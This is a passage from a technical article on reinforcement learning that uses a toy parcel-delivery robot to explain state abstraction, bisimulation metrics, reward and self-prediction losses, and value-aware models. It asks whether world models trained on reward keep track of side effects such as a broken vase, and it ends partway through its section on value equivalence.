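# What reward-trained world models leave out: state abstraction, value equivalence and side effects

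## Background: rewards, learned models and side effects

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number that a designer assigns to events, such as one point for each parcel delivered. Many agents also learn a world model, a function that predicts the results of an action, and use it to compare courses of action before acting. An agent can plan well even if its model omits everything that doesn't affect its reward.

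Some of what a model omits may matter to people. Designers seldom write a reward that covers everything they value, so an agent can break, move or use up things its reward does not measure. Researchers call these changes side effects. Whether a trained agent's world model includes them is partly a mathematical question and partly an empirical one, and both parts depend on a few definitions.

### Rewards, policies and values

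The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $P(s' \mid s,a)$ giving the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

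A small delivery task illustrates these concepts. It is adapted from a standard example in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), in which an agent rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase of water in its path. Here, a robot in a hall has three actions. "Short" delivers a parcel in one step, gives a reward of 1 and breaks the vase if it is intact. "Long" takes two steps through a detour, gives a reward of 0 on the first and 1 on the second, and leaves the vase as it is. "Wait" gives a reward of 0 and changes nothing. In the detour, every action completes the delivery. After each delivery, the robot is back in the hall with another parcel. A broken vase stays broken, and Short gives the same reward whether or not the vase is already broken. The discount factor is 0.9. Each state records the robot's place (hall or detour) and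 the vase's condition (intact or broken), so there are four states.

A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always take Short" is a policy. What it earns from time $t$ onwards is the return, the discounted sum of rewards:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives two reasons for the discount. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when the interaction never ends, and it puts more weight on early rewards. One can also read $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the interaction stops at the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent then expects to run for about ten steps.

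The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state, $V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s, \pi]$. Because the return contains itself one step later, the value satisfies an equation of the same shape, and the right-hand side of that equation is useful as an operation in its own right. It is the Bellman operator for the policy:

$$(T^{\pi}V)(s) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s)\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

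The operator takes any guess $V$ about the values and returns a new guess, which is one step of real reward plus the discounted old guess for where that step leads. According to *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), the update brings a predicted value function closer to the true value of the policy. For the policy that always takes Short, starting from a guess of 0 everywhere, one application gives the hall a value of 1, the next gives $1 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.9$, and the next gives 2.71. After $n$ applications the value is $10(1 - 0.9^n)$, which converges to 10, the only value the operator does not change.

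The same number comes out directly. With the vase already broken, always taking Short satisfies $V = 1 + 0.9V$, so $V = 10$. With the vase intact, the first delivery pays 1 and leads to the hall with a broken vase, so the value is $1 + 0.9 \times 10$, which is again 10. For the policy that always takes Long, the hall is worth $0.9$ times the detour, and the detour is worth 1 plus $0.9$ times the hall. Together these give

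$$V = 0.9\,(1 + 0.9V) = 0.9 + 0.81V, \qquad V = \frac{0.9}{0.19} \approx 4.74$$

This figure is also the same whether the vase is intact or broken. The transition function includes the vase's condition, since Short changes it, but no value depends on that condition.

Always taking the short route is the best policy, and it is worth about 5.26 more than always taking the long one. A single detour loses much less. A robot that takes Long once and Short ever after earns $0.9 + 0.81 \times 10 = 9$, a loss of 1, the same as it would lose by waiting for one step. But nothing in the reward compensates for even that small loss. Amodei and colleagues point out more generally that a designer who rewards one aspect of a large environment implicitly treats the rest as if it didn't matter, and that an agent may then cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage on its task.

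### Encoders, latent states and world models

A real robot receives observations, such as camera images, rather than states, and these observations may show only part of its surroundings. The history of observations and actions up to time $t$ is $h_t = (o_0, a_0, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$. An encoder is a network $\phi$ that compresses this history, or sometimes only the latest observation, into a vector $z_t = \phi(h_t)$, called the latent state. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, stresses that the latent state need not correspond one-to-one with the true state of the environment.

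World models come in two broad forms. A model in observation space predicts the next image, $p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$, where $\theta$ stands for the learned parameters. A model in latent space predicts the next latent state, $p_\theta(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$, and does not have to produce an image. Planning with either form also requires a prediction of reward or value.

*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) runs a planner on a video-based world model, which shows how an agent uses these predictions. The planner draws 256 candidate sequences of actions and rolls each forward through the model for up to 32 steps. It scores every sequence by the sum of its predicted rewards, keeps the best 32, and draws new candidates near those. After four rounds, the agent carries out the first part of the plan, and it plans again every 16 steps. The planner compares sequences only by predicted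 reward. If a broken vase doesn't affect that reward, deleting it from an otherwise exact model changes neither the scores nor the choice of plan.

The delivery task permits such a deletion because a model with two states, hall and detour, gives every policy that ignores the vase the same value as the full four-state model. Bisimulation theory describes when an agent may merge states in this way. The theory of value equivalence, which the game-playing system MuZero draws on, describes when a model only needs to get values right. How much a latent state should keep depends on its use. *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) distinguishes a state that suffices for predicting future observations from one that suffices for control. A state that suffices for prediction may lack distinctions that affect reward, while one that suffices for control can discard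 detail needed to reconstruct the image faithfully.

### Controllable and reward-relevant features

Sorting the features of a state on two axes makes it easier to see what a model can safely discard. A feature is controllable if the agent's actions can change it, at once or later. It is reward-irrelevant if it changes neither present nor future reward, whatever the agent does, and reward-relevant otherwise. *Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced this four-way classification with the example of a person who opens a curtain to let in sunlight and scares away a bird, while a plane crosses the sky. *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) applies it to driving. The last column below applies it to the delivery hall, with a lockable door and a video screen added to fill the two lower rows.

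| Kind of feature | Opening a curtain | Driving a car | Delivering parcels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable, reward-relevant | The curtain | Speed, position and direction | The robot's position |
| Controllable, reward-irrelevant | The bird | Choice of music | The vase |
| Uncontrollable, reward-relevant | The weather | The weather | A door that other people lock |
| Uncontrollable, reward-irrelevant | The plane | Remote scenery | A video playing on a screen |

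Side effects belong mainly in the second row, and distractors, such as the video, belong in the fourth. Wang and colleagues use "noise distractors" more broadly, for every feature that an agent can ignore without loss, so their term covers both the bird and the plane. The narrower usage suits the study of side effects better because an agent can harm the bird but not the plane.

The two works disagree about the third row. Wang and colleagues hold that optimal control needs only features that are both controllable and reward-relevant. They assume that the uncontrollable part of the state evolves on its own, does not influence the controllable part, and contributes a separate term to the reward. The expected sum of that term is then the same under every policy, so it cannot change which policy is best. For example, opening the curtain is the best plan whether the day is sunny or dull. Liu and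 colleagues reply that the independence assumption is too restrictive. Rain changes how one should drive, although no driver controls the rain. Wang and colleagues also warn against ignoring the wind while sailing, so the disagreement is about how often real tasks satisfy the independence condition.

The two papers agree on the second row, which covers controllable features with no bearing on reward. Wang and colleagues write that a model can safely discard these features, and Liu and colleagues leave them out of what the policy receives. "Safely" here means without loss of return, so by this standard a model can discard information about the frightened bird and the broken vase.

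Discarding information according to whether the agent can control it has a different result. *CF-JEPA* (2026) describes a world model, trained without reward data, that splits the latent state into controllable and uncontrollable parts and uses only the controllable part for control. A perfect split would drop the video but keep the vase, because the agent can affect the vase.

CausalDreamer modifies a current world model to separate information along both axes, controllability and relevance to reward. It starts from an encoder trained only to allow reconstruction of the video frame. Jha and colleagues note that this training gives the latent state no explicit mechanism for separating the four kinds of information. They re-encode the latent state into four groups, feed the agent's action only to the two controllable groups, and predict reward only from the two reward-relevant groups. On a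 scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1, planning with the new model scored 0.199 on ten familiar tasks, against 0.175 for the original, and 0.307 on six altered versions, against 0.246. Neither model did meaningfully better than random actions in four new environments. When Jha and colleagues changed only the background of a scene, most of the resulting change in the latent state was outside the reward-relevant groups. This test used a distractor, so it doesn't show which groups would represent an object that the agent itself disturbs. All four networks also read the whole frame, so a group may contain information that doesn't match its label.

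Delay is one of two complications that affect where a side effect falls. Liu and colleagues count a feature as controllable only if the latest action affects it directly, so they class surrounding cars as uncontrollable even though the cars react to the driver. Many side effects also happen through intermediate steps. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) give the example of an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. The vase breaks later, whatever the agent does in the meantime. The broader definition of controllable, which also counts later changes, keeps this vase in the second row.

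A side effect can also alter reward indirectly. Suppose that shards on the floor cut the average payment for each later short delivery from 1 to 0.9. The reward still does not measure the vase, but the vase is now reward-relevant. Always taking Short is worth 9 once the vase is broken and $1 + 0.9 \times 9 = 9.1$ while it is intact. An accurate model of value would have to represent this difference of 0.1. The best policy still breaks the vase, because taking one detour first would be worth only $0.9 + 0.81 \times 9.1 \approx 8.27$.

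Neither axis measures harm. Krakovna and colleagues exclude outcomes that would have occurred under a default course of action, such as doing nothing, because the agent did not cause them. In the delivery task, the default is Wait. The remaining outcomes may be good or bad, and *Be Considerate* (2021) points out that an effect that is positive for one agent may be negative for another. Amodei and colleagues nonetheless expect side effects to be negative on average, because such effects tend to push the environment away from a status quo that may reflect human preferences. This expectation is the reason for impact penalties, which reduce an agent's reward according to how much it changes its surroundings.

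### Representation, prediction and avoidance

An agent can "take account of" the vase in three senses. Its latent state may represent the vase, meaning that one could recover the vase's condition from that state. Its model may predict that Short breaks the vase and that Long does not. The agent may also avoid breaking the vase. Each of these does not guarantee the next.

A model's latent state can represent a vase even if the model never predicts that the vase will break. Imagine a robot that took only the long route during training. Every image contained an intact vase, so an encoder trained to reconstruct images would probably record it, but no training example showed what Short does. The model might therefore predict an intact vase after every action. Kim states the general principle that a model trained only to predict the transitions it has seen can learn which events go together without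 learning how the system would evolve under different actions. Jha and colleagues report a related failure in current video-based world models, which can generate plausible frames that don't reflect the action taken.

Being able to predict a side effect does not make the robot avoid it. A robot with an exact model of all four states will predict the breakage with certainty and still choose Short, because 10 exceeds 4.74 and breaking the vase carries no penalty. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) describes a case where even a method designed to infer human preferences does not prevent the breakage. The method infers what a person, Alice, wants from the state of the room in which she has been acting, and its features include a broken vase. In one test, the vase stood far from any sensible route for Alice but directly on the robot's route. Alice would never have broken it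 on her way, so the intact vase revealed nothing about her wishes. The method gave the feature a weight near zero, and the robot walked through the vase.

Sparing the vase also doesn't show that a robot's network represents it. If the detour were the quicker route, a robot with no trace of the vase in its network would spare it every time. Tests of avoidance are therefore more informative when avoidance means giving up reward. *HarvestBench* (2026) measures what agents built on large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, will give up to avoid killing animals. It contrasts this with SafeLife, an earlier test environment that records whether an agent destroys objects in its path but not what the agent would give up to spare them. In the delivery task, a single detour loses the robot 1 unit of reward, and always taking the long route loses it about 5.26. A robot that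 accepts this loss has passed a harder test than one that spares the vase without losing any reward, but its route alone does not show whether the choice came from a prediction about the vase or a trained habit of taking the detour.

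## Theory: which states an agent may treat as the same

The two-state model of the delivery task works because it treats the hall with an intact vase and the hall with a broken one as a single state. Any mapping that groups states like this is a state abstraction. How many states an agent may merge depends on what it needs to preserve. An agent that must predict the reward of every action can merge fewer states than one that only needs to know which action is best.

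### A hierarchy of abstractions

Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, rank the main rules for merging states from strictest to most permissive. Most of the rules refer to the action value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, which is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the agent follows the best policy afterwards, and $V^*(s)$, the optimal value of the state, is the largest $Q^*(s,a)$ over all actions. In the delivery task, $Q^*$ in the hall is 10 for Short and 9 for Long or Wait. In the detour it is 10 for every action.

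The table lists the five rules, and its last two columns show the fewest groups each rule allows for the four states of the delivery task. One column uses the original rewards. In the other, any delivery begun while shards are on the floor gives a reward of 0.8 instead of 1, whichever route the agent takes.

| Rule | What merged states must share | Groups, original rewards | Groups, shards cut pay to 0.8 |
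|---|---|---|---|
| Model-irrelevance | The reward of every action, and its probability of leading to each group | 2 | 4 |
| $Q^{\pi}$-irrelevance | The value of every action, under every policy that acts alike in the merged states | 2 | 4 |
| $Q^*$-irrelevance | The value of every action under the best policy | 2 | 4 |
| $a^*$-irrelevance | A best action and its value | 1 | 3 |
| $\pi^*$-irrelevance | A best action | 1 | 1 |

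An abstraction that satisfies one rule also satisfies every rule below it. With the original rewards, even model-irrelevance, the strictest rule, merges the intact and broken vase, because its definition still depends on reward. All five rules therefore allow the agent to forget the vase, so excessive compression is not the cause. The $a^*$ rule also merges the hall with the detour, since Short is a best action in all four states and is always worth 10.

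When shards reduce the reward, the optimal value of the hall is 8.2 with an intact vase and 8 with a broken one, and the top three rules distinguish all four states. The $a^*$ rule merges only the two states with a broken vase, which both have value 8. The $\pi^*$ rule still merges all four states, because Short remains a best action in each of them.

Model-irrelevance and the two $Q$ rules give the same counts here, but they can differ. At a discount factor of 0.9, a state that gives a reward of 0.9 now is worth the same as a state that gives a reward of 1 after one step. A $Q^*$-irrelevant abstraction can merge the two states, but a model-irrelevant one cannot, because it must also predict when the reward arrives.

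Merging states that share only a best action can mislead a planner. For example, a lobby might have two doors, one leading to a hall with an intact vase (a state worth 8.2) and the other to an otherwise identical hall with a broken vase (a state worth 8). Short is the best action in both halls, so the $\pi^*$ rule merges them, and a planner that uses the merged state has no basis for preferring the first door. The rule's appeal is practical. Jong and Stone, who proposed policy irrelevance as a basis for ignoring a feature, objected that checking whether states share a one-step model requires the true model of the environment. They proposed instead to discover abstractions in easy tasks and transfer them to hard ones.

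### The bisimulation relation

Model-irrelevance is also called bisimulation, an older term from the study of concurrent processes in computer science. Two processes are bisimilar if each can match every transition the other makes, and the resulting processes are also bisimilar. Givan, Dean and Greig adapted the idea to Markov decision processes in 2003 by adding rewards. The survey *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) treats the two terms as equivalent.

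Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, gives the definition as follows. Take a relation that sorts the states into groups. It is a bisimulation relation if any two states $s$ and $t$ in the same group satisfy, for every action $a$ and every group $C$,

$$R(s,a) = R(t,a) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{s' \in C} P(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{s' \in C} P(s' \mid t,a)$$

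Several relations may meet these conditions, and the one that keeps each state in its own group always does. Two states are bisimilar if at least one bisimulation relation puts them together. The largest bisimulation relation puts every pair of bisimilar states together.

The definition's test for whether two states belong together refers to the groups themselves, so an algorithm starts with all states in one group and splits a group only when it must. In the original delivery task, the first pass compares rewards. The reward for Long is 0 in the hall and 1 in the detour, so the algorithm separates the hall states from the detour states. The next pass compares where each action leads. From either hall state, Short and Wait lead to a hall state and Long leads to a detour state. Both detour states lead to the hall. No further split is needed, so the algorithm stops with two groups, neither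 of which records the vase.

An exact relation cannot capture that two states are nearly the same. If shards cut each payment by a millionth, the algorithm would return four groups. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012, first presented in 2004) illustrates the problem with four states and one action. Only one state gives any reward, and two of the others are bisimilar if and only if their probabilities of reaching it match exactly. In practice, transition probabilities usually come from data or estimates, and two estimates will almost never be exactly equal. Ferns and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no relation with a distance.

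### The bisimulation metric

The distance between two states combines the difference in their immediate rewards with the distance between the places they lead to. In the version that Castro uses,

$$d(s,t) = \max_{a}\Big[\,|R(s,a) - R(t,a)| + \gamma\, W_d\big(P(\cdot \mid s,a),\, P(\cdot \mid t,a)\big)\Big]$$

Here $W_d$ is the Wasserstein (or Kantorovich) distance between two probability distributions over next states. Ferns and colleagues explain it as a transport problem, in which one distribution gives the supply of probability at each state and the other gives the demand. Each plan for meeting the demand has a total, found by multiplying each amount of probability moved from a state $u$ to a state $v$ by $d(u,v)$ and adding the results. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest such total. For example, if an action leaves the vase intact with probability 0.7 from one state and 0.5 from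 another, the plan must move a probability of 0.2 from "intact" to "broken". If those two outcomes are 0.5 apart, the Wasserstein distance is 0.1. If they are at distance 0, the Wasserstein distance is also 0, however much probability must be moved.

The distance appears on both sides of the equation, as the value function does in the Bellman equation, and repeated updates starting from 0 likewise converge to it. The solution is unique, and it is 0 exactly when two states are bisimilar. Mathematicians call it a pseudometric because two different states can be at distance 0.

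Each action in the delivery task has only one outcome. Castro proves that in such a case the Wasserstein distance is the distance between the two next states, so no transport plans are needed. Let $x$ be the distance between the two hall states and $y$ the distance between the two detour states. With the original rewards, Short gives reward 1 in both hall states and leads to the hall with a broken vase, so it contributes 0. Long contributes $0.9y$ and Wait contributes $0.9x$. In the detour, every action gives reward 1 and leads back to the hall, so $y = 0.9x$. The only solution is $x = y = 0$, so the states with intact and broken vases merge.

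Now let shards cut the pay to 0.8. The three actions contribute the following amounts to the distance between the hall states:

- Short pays 1 or 0.8 and leads both times to the hall with a broken vase, which gives 0.2.
- Long pays 0 both times and leads to the two detour states, which gives $0.9y$, where $y = 0.2 + 0.9x$.
- Wait pays 0 both times and changes nothing, which gives $0.9x$.

Long gives the largest amount, so

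$$x = 0.9\,(0.2 + 0.9x) = 0.18 + 0.81x, \qquad x = \frac{0.18}{0.19} \approx 0.95$$

Short contributes little because it breaks the vase, which removes the difference between the two states. Long preserves the difference, so the lower reward recurs with every delivery.

The choice of the Wasserstein distance affects what the metric discards. Total variation, a simpler alternative, measures how much two distributions differ in the probability they assign to each state, ignoring how similar the states are. *Methods for Computing State Similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Castro and colleagues, 2012) defines a metric that uses it. In the original delivery task, where no reward depends on the vase, this metric puts the two hall states at distance 9. The action Wait leaves the vase intact in one state and broken in the other, and total variation counts these as entirely different outcomes.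 This metric therefore keeps the vase, but only because it distinguishes all such outcomes, including those that differ only in the frame of a video playing in the background.

### Why the distance bounds the difference in value

Ferns and colleagues show that states close together in the bisimulation metric have similar optimal values. With the version of the metric above, the bound is

$$|V^*(s) - V^*(t)| \le d(s,t)$$

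The proof follows the usual computation of optimal values. Begin with a guess $V_0 = 0$ for every state. The bound holds for this guess, since all the differences are 0. Each later guess $V_{n+1}$ is the best available sum of one reward and the discounted old guess for the next state. If the bound holds for $V_n$, then

$$|V_{n+1}(s) - V_{n+1}(t)| \le \max_a\Big[\,|R(s,a) - R(t,a)| + \gamma\,\Big|\sum_u \big(P(u \mid s,a) - P(u \mid t,a)\big)V_n(u)\Big|\,\Big] \le d(s,t)$$

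The first inequality holds because the gap between two maxima is never larger than the largest gap for a single action. The second follows from the transport plan. Moving a unit of probability from $u$ to $v$ changes the expected value of the next state by $V_n(u) - V_n(v)$, which by assumption is at most $d(u,v)$. The total change is therefore at most the sum of $d(u,v)$ over all moves in the plan, weighted by the probability moved. The same bound then holds for every later guess, and so for the optimal values, which those guesses approach.

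The bound is only an upper limit, so the distance between two states can exceed their difference in optimal value. In the task where shards cut pay, the hall states differ by 0.2 in optimal value but by about 0.95 in distance. The excess comes from the maximum over actions, which includes actions that a good agent would never take. For a robot that always takes Long, the hall is worth 4.74 with an intact vase and 3.79 with a broken one, a gap of 0.95. The metric therefore equals the difference the vase makes under a policy that protects it. Castro calls this feature pessimism and describes it as desirable for some purposes, such as guaranteeing safe behaviour, but too restrictive for many others.

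The gap can be much larger. In Castro's example, two states each offer a reward of $K$ at every step, one through action $a$ and the other through action $b$. At a discount factor of 0.9, both states have an optimal value of $10K$, yet the distance between them is also $10K$, because the metric compares $a$ with $a$ and $b$ with $b$. An earlier variant, lax bisimulation, can match different actions and puts these two states at distance 0, but its distances still depend on bad actions.

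### Distances under a single policy

Castro's on-policy bisimulation replaces the maximum with an average over what a given policy actually does. Write $R^{\pi}_s$ for the expected reward in state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and $P^{\pi}_s$ for the distribution of next states. The distance is

$$d^{\pi}(s,t) = |R^{\pi}_s - R^{\pi}_t| + \gamma\, W_{d^{\pi}}\big(P^{\pi}_s, P^{\pi}_t\big)$$

and it bounds the difference in $V^{\pi}$, the value under that policy. For the robot that always takes Short, the two hall states pay 1 and 0.8 and both lead to the hall with a broken vase. The on-policy distance is 0.2, which equals the difference in value.

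An encoder built on this distance can discard more because it may ignore any difference that appears only after actions the policy avoids. Suppose shards reduce the reward for long deliveries but not for short ones. Short is still the best action in the hall and is still worth 10 whether or not the vase is broken. The ordinary metric puts the two hall states 0.95 apart because the shards reduce the reward under Long. The on-policy distance for a robot that always takes Short is 0, so the abstraction drops the vase's condition. If a designer later told this robot to take Long, its state would lack the information needed to predict its reward. Proper value equivalence, a relation between models rather than states, also depends on which policies are considered.

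On-policy distances can also be larger than ordinary bisimulation distances. Under the original rewards, which don't depend on the vase, a robot might take Long while the vase is intact and Short once it is broken. The hall's value under this policy is 4.74 with the vase intact and 10 with it broken, and the on-policy distance between the two states is $1/0.19 \approx 5.26$. Their ordinary bisimulation distance is 0. The on-policy metric separates them because the robot's actions depend on the vase, even though the rewards don't.

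The same dependence appears in work on distractors. In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) study tasks whose hidden state has a relevant part and a noise part that changes independently of everything else. They prove that the exact bisimulation metric puts any two observations that differ only in noise at distance 0. The on-policy metric does the same if the policy ignores the noise. Bisimulation doesn't consider whether the agent can control a feature, so it discards a vase that is irrelevant to reward just as it discards noise.

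### Reward prediction and self-prediction

Agents that learn from images seldom compute any of these distances exactly. Many instead train an encoder whose latent state suffices to predict the reward of each action (reward prediction) and the next latent state (self-prediction). Together, these two conditions amount to model-irrelevance.

Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, turn the conditions into two quantities to minimise. A small model predicts reward $\bar R$ and transitions $\bar P$ from the latent state $\phi(s)$. The errors are

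$$L_R(s,a) = |R(s,a) - \bar R(\phi(s),a)|, \qquad L_P(s,a) = W\big(\phi P(\cdot \mid s,a),\ \bar P(\cdot \mid \phi(s),a)\big)$$

where $\phi P$ is the distribution that results from drawing the true next state and encoding it. Their motivating case is the video game Pong. The Atari system used in research produces 33,600 pixel values for each observation, but the positions and velocities of three objects are enough to play.

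If both errors are 0 for all states and actions, the encoder never maps two states with different values to the same latent state. This guarantee covers every policy whose value changes by at most some constant $K$ per unit of distance in the latent space. If the errors are small but not 0, let $L_R^{\infty}$ and $L_P^{\infty}$ be the largest ones anywhere. Then an action's value in the latent model differs from its true value by at most

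$$\frac{L_R^{\infty} + \gamma K L_P^{\infty}}{1-\gamma}$$

The bound has this divisor because an error recurs at every step. In the task where shards cut every reward to 0.8, an encoder that records only the robot's place gives a latent model that predicts every transition between places correctly, so $L_P^{\infty} = 0$. The model's best single estimate of the reward is 0.9, which is off by 0.1 whether the true reward is 1 or 0.8, so the bound is $0.1/0.1 = 1$. The model assigns always taking Short a value of $0.9/0.1 = 9$, while the true value is 8.2 with an intact vase and 8 with a broken one. The error is therefore 1 when the vase is broken, even though the two merged states differ in value by only 0.2.

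Training cannot measure a network's errors in every state, so in practice it minimises their average over the states the agent visits. Gelada and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for the average error in value. This weaker guarantee allows large errors in rarely visited states, which matters for side effects. A robot that always takes Short sees the intact vase once, before its first delivery, and every later observation contains shards. An encoder could misrepresent the intact vase completely and barely change the average error.

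The two conditions allow an encoder to discard the vase but don't require it to. An encoder that copied the full state would also predict reward and its own next output perfectly. Bisimulation picks out the coarsest encoder that meets the conditions, but training on $L_R$ and $L_P$ may not find it. Methods that train on the metric itself, such as Deep Bisimulation for Control, push the encoder more directly to discard the vase. Luo and colleagues describe the common aim of these methods as an isometric embedding, in which the distance between two latent states equals the behavioural distance between the observations. If that distance is 0, the two latent states must coincide, so training would penalise an encoder that kept the vase.

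### How the conditions fit together

*Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) shows that many methods that look different aim at combinations of a few conditions. It also extends the hierarchy to agents that see only part of their surroundings and must encode a history of observations. It places observation-predictive abstractions, whose latent states suffice to predict the reward and the next observation, above the self-predictive level. Every observation-predictive encoder is also self-predictive, and every encoder whose latent states predict both the reward and the next latent state also preserves $Q^*$. The reverse implications can fail. For example, if the camera shows the vase, a self-predictive encoder can drop the vase's condition, but an observation-predictive encoder has to keep it because it affects the next image.

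One of their theorems concerns agents that never learn an explicit reward model. If the latent state yields the correct $Q^*$ and predicts its own successor, then the reward follows by subtraction:

$$R_z(z,a) = Q^*(z,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q^*(z',a')\Big]$$

For Short in the hall with the original rewards, this is $10 - 0.9 \times 10 = 1$, and for Long it is $9 - 0.9 \times 10 = 0$, both of which are correct. An agent trained to estimate values, with self-prediction as an additional task, therefore meets both of DeepMDP's conditions once its training succeeds. Ni and colleagues use the theorem to classify existing systems. DeepMDP and EfficientZero, a later game-playing system, have optimal values, reward prediction and self-prediction as training objectives. MuZero has the first two but not self-prediction, and Ni and colleagues list the abstraction it learns as unknown.

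They also tested the levels by giving otherwise identical agents different training objectives. In simulated robot-control tasks with 16 to 256 added dimensions of random noise, agents trained to predict observations lost performance much faster than self-predictive agents as the noise grew. Across 20 grid-world tasks with clean observations and rare rewards, the agents that predicted observations learned fastest on average. Training an encoder to predict observations, which would make it keep a visible vase, can therefore improve reward in some tasks and lower it in others.

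### Collapse and the limits of samples

Self-prediction alone has a trivial solution. An encoder that maps every observation to the same vector $c$ can predict its next latent state perfectly, since that state is always $c$. In the delivery task, such an encoder would have no self-prediction error but would record neither the vase nor the robot's location. Reward prediction rules this out, because Long gives a reward of 0 in the hall and 1 in the detour, and a single latent state can't predict both rewards. The fewer states the rewards distinguish, the less reward prediction does to stop the encoder from merging states.

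Many systems also use stop-gradient. Training adjusts the network's prediction towards the encoding of the next observation but holds that encoding fixed, so it is not changed to make the prediction easier. Ni and colleagues prove that, for a linear encoder whose transition model is always fully fitted, this prevents total collapse, because an encoder that starts with independent dimensions keeps them. In their robot-control experiments with nonlinear networks, encoders lost many of their 50 latent dimensions without stop-gradient and fewer with it. Returns were also lower without it. A self-predictive network may therefore carry information that the reward did not require, though retaining dimensions does not guarantee that it retains any particular feature.

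The exact metric is also hard to compute. The standard algorithm needs a list of all states, which is not available when observations are images, and it repeatedly solves a transport problem for every pair of states and every action. In tests by Ferns, Castro and colleagues, it took 41 seconds on a grid world with 36 states at a discount factor of 0.9 and failed to finish on grids with 100 and 196 states. An approximation that drew ten sample transitions for each state and action took about 10 and 40 minutes on the two larger grids.

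Castro's sampling method for deterministic tasks does not need to update every pair of states at once. It samples two transitions with the same action and raises the estimated distance between their starting states if the new comparison gives a larger value. The estimates converge to the true metric provided that every pair of transitions continues to be sampled. An agent that mostly repeats one action does not supply such data. In the task where shards reduce the reward on both routes, a robot that only ever took Short would estimate a distance of 0.2 between the hall states and never reach 0.95.

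Randomness makes samples misleading even with full coverage. Suppose two bisimilar states each lead to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability. Independent samples from the two states will disagree half the time, so a method that averages the distances between samples gives half the distance from A to B, when the correct answer is 0. The self-prediction error has a related bias, because each recorded step contains only one next observation, while the condition concerns the whole distribution. Ni and colleagues prove that the usual training losses overstate the ideal error in random environments and match it in deterministic ones.

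Sparse rewards cause the opposite mistake. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, point out that an encoder and a policy usually learn together. If the agent has seen almost no reward, nearly all its trajectories look alike, and the encoder may merge states that differ only in rewards far in the future. Side effects that reduce reward only after a long delay are vulnerable to this error. The broken vase might reduce the reward a hundred deliveries later, which would make it reward-relevant, but the encoder could discard it before the agent saw the loss.

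One of their remedies adds a task called inverse dynamics, which does not depend on the reward. The network must infer from two successive latent states which action the agent took. In the delivery task, Short and Wait both begin and end in the hall, so the network cannot distinguish them if the latent states record only the robot's place. If the vase was intact before and broken after, the action must have been Short. Unlike reward prediction, inverse dynamics can train the encoder to record the vase even when breaking it does not reduce the reward.

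## Theory: models that need only predict value

State abstraction removes a feature by merging the states that differ only in that feature. An agent can also keep every state but use a model that is wrong about some of the transitions between them. An agent that plans by comparing values loses no return if these errors leave the values unchanged, and the theory of value equivalence describes which errors do. MuZero, a program that learned Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games without access to their rules, trains its model on a similar principle.

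### Value-aware model learning

The usual way to fit a model is maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the recorded transitions most probable. Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, called this "an overkill" for planning, because it takes no account of the decision problem or of the algorithm that will solve it. Their alternative, value-aware model learning (VAML), judges a model by the values of the states it predicts. Farahmand's later version, IterVAML, uses the agent's current value estimate $V$. For a state $s$ and an action $a$, its loss is

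$$\Big|\sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') - \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big|^2$$

where $P$ gives the true transition probabilities and $\hat P$ the model's.

*Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that two next states with the same value are interchangeable under VAML, while maximum likelihood penalises a model for predicting one in place of the other. In the original delivery task, the hall with an intact vase and the hall with a broken one have the same value, so VAML does not penalise a model for confusing them.

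A single value function can constrain a model very little. If the agent always takes Short, every state is worth 10, including the detour, so any transition model has a loss of 0 with this $V$. A model in which Long leads straight back to the hall would still give Long its correct action value of 9. The loss constrains the model more where value changes sharply between nearby states. *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* notes that a small error in the predicted state can then produce a large error in value, as it might for a robot at the top of a staircase.

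### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a relation between models. Choose a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal V$, each of which assigns a number to every state. Two models are value equivalent with respect to these sets if

$$T^{\pi}v = \tilde T^{\pi}v \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and every } v \in \mathcal V$$

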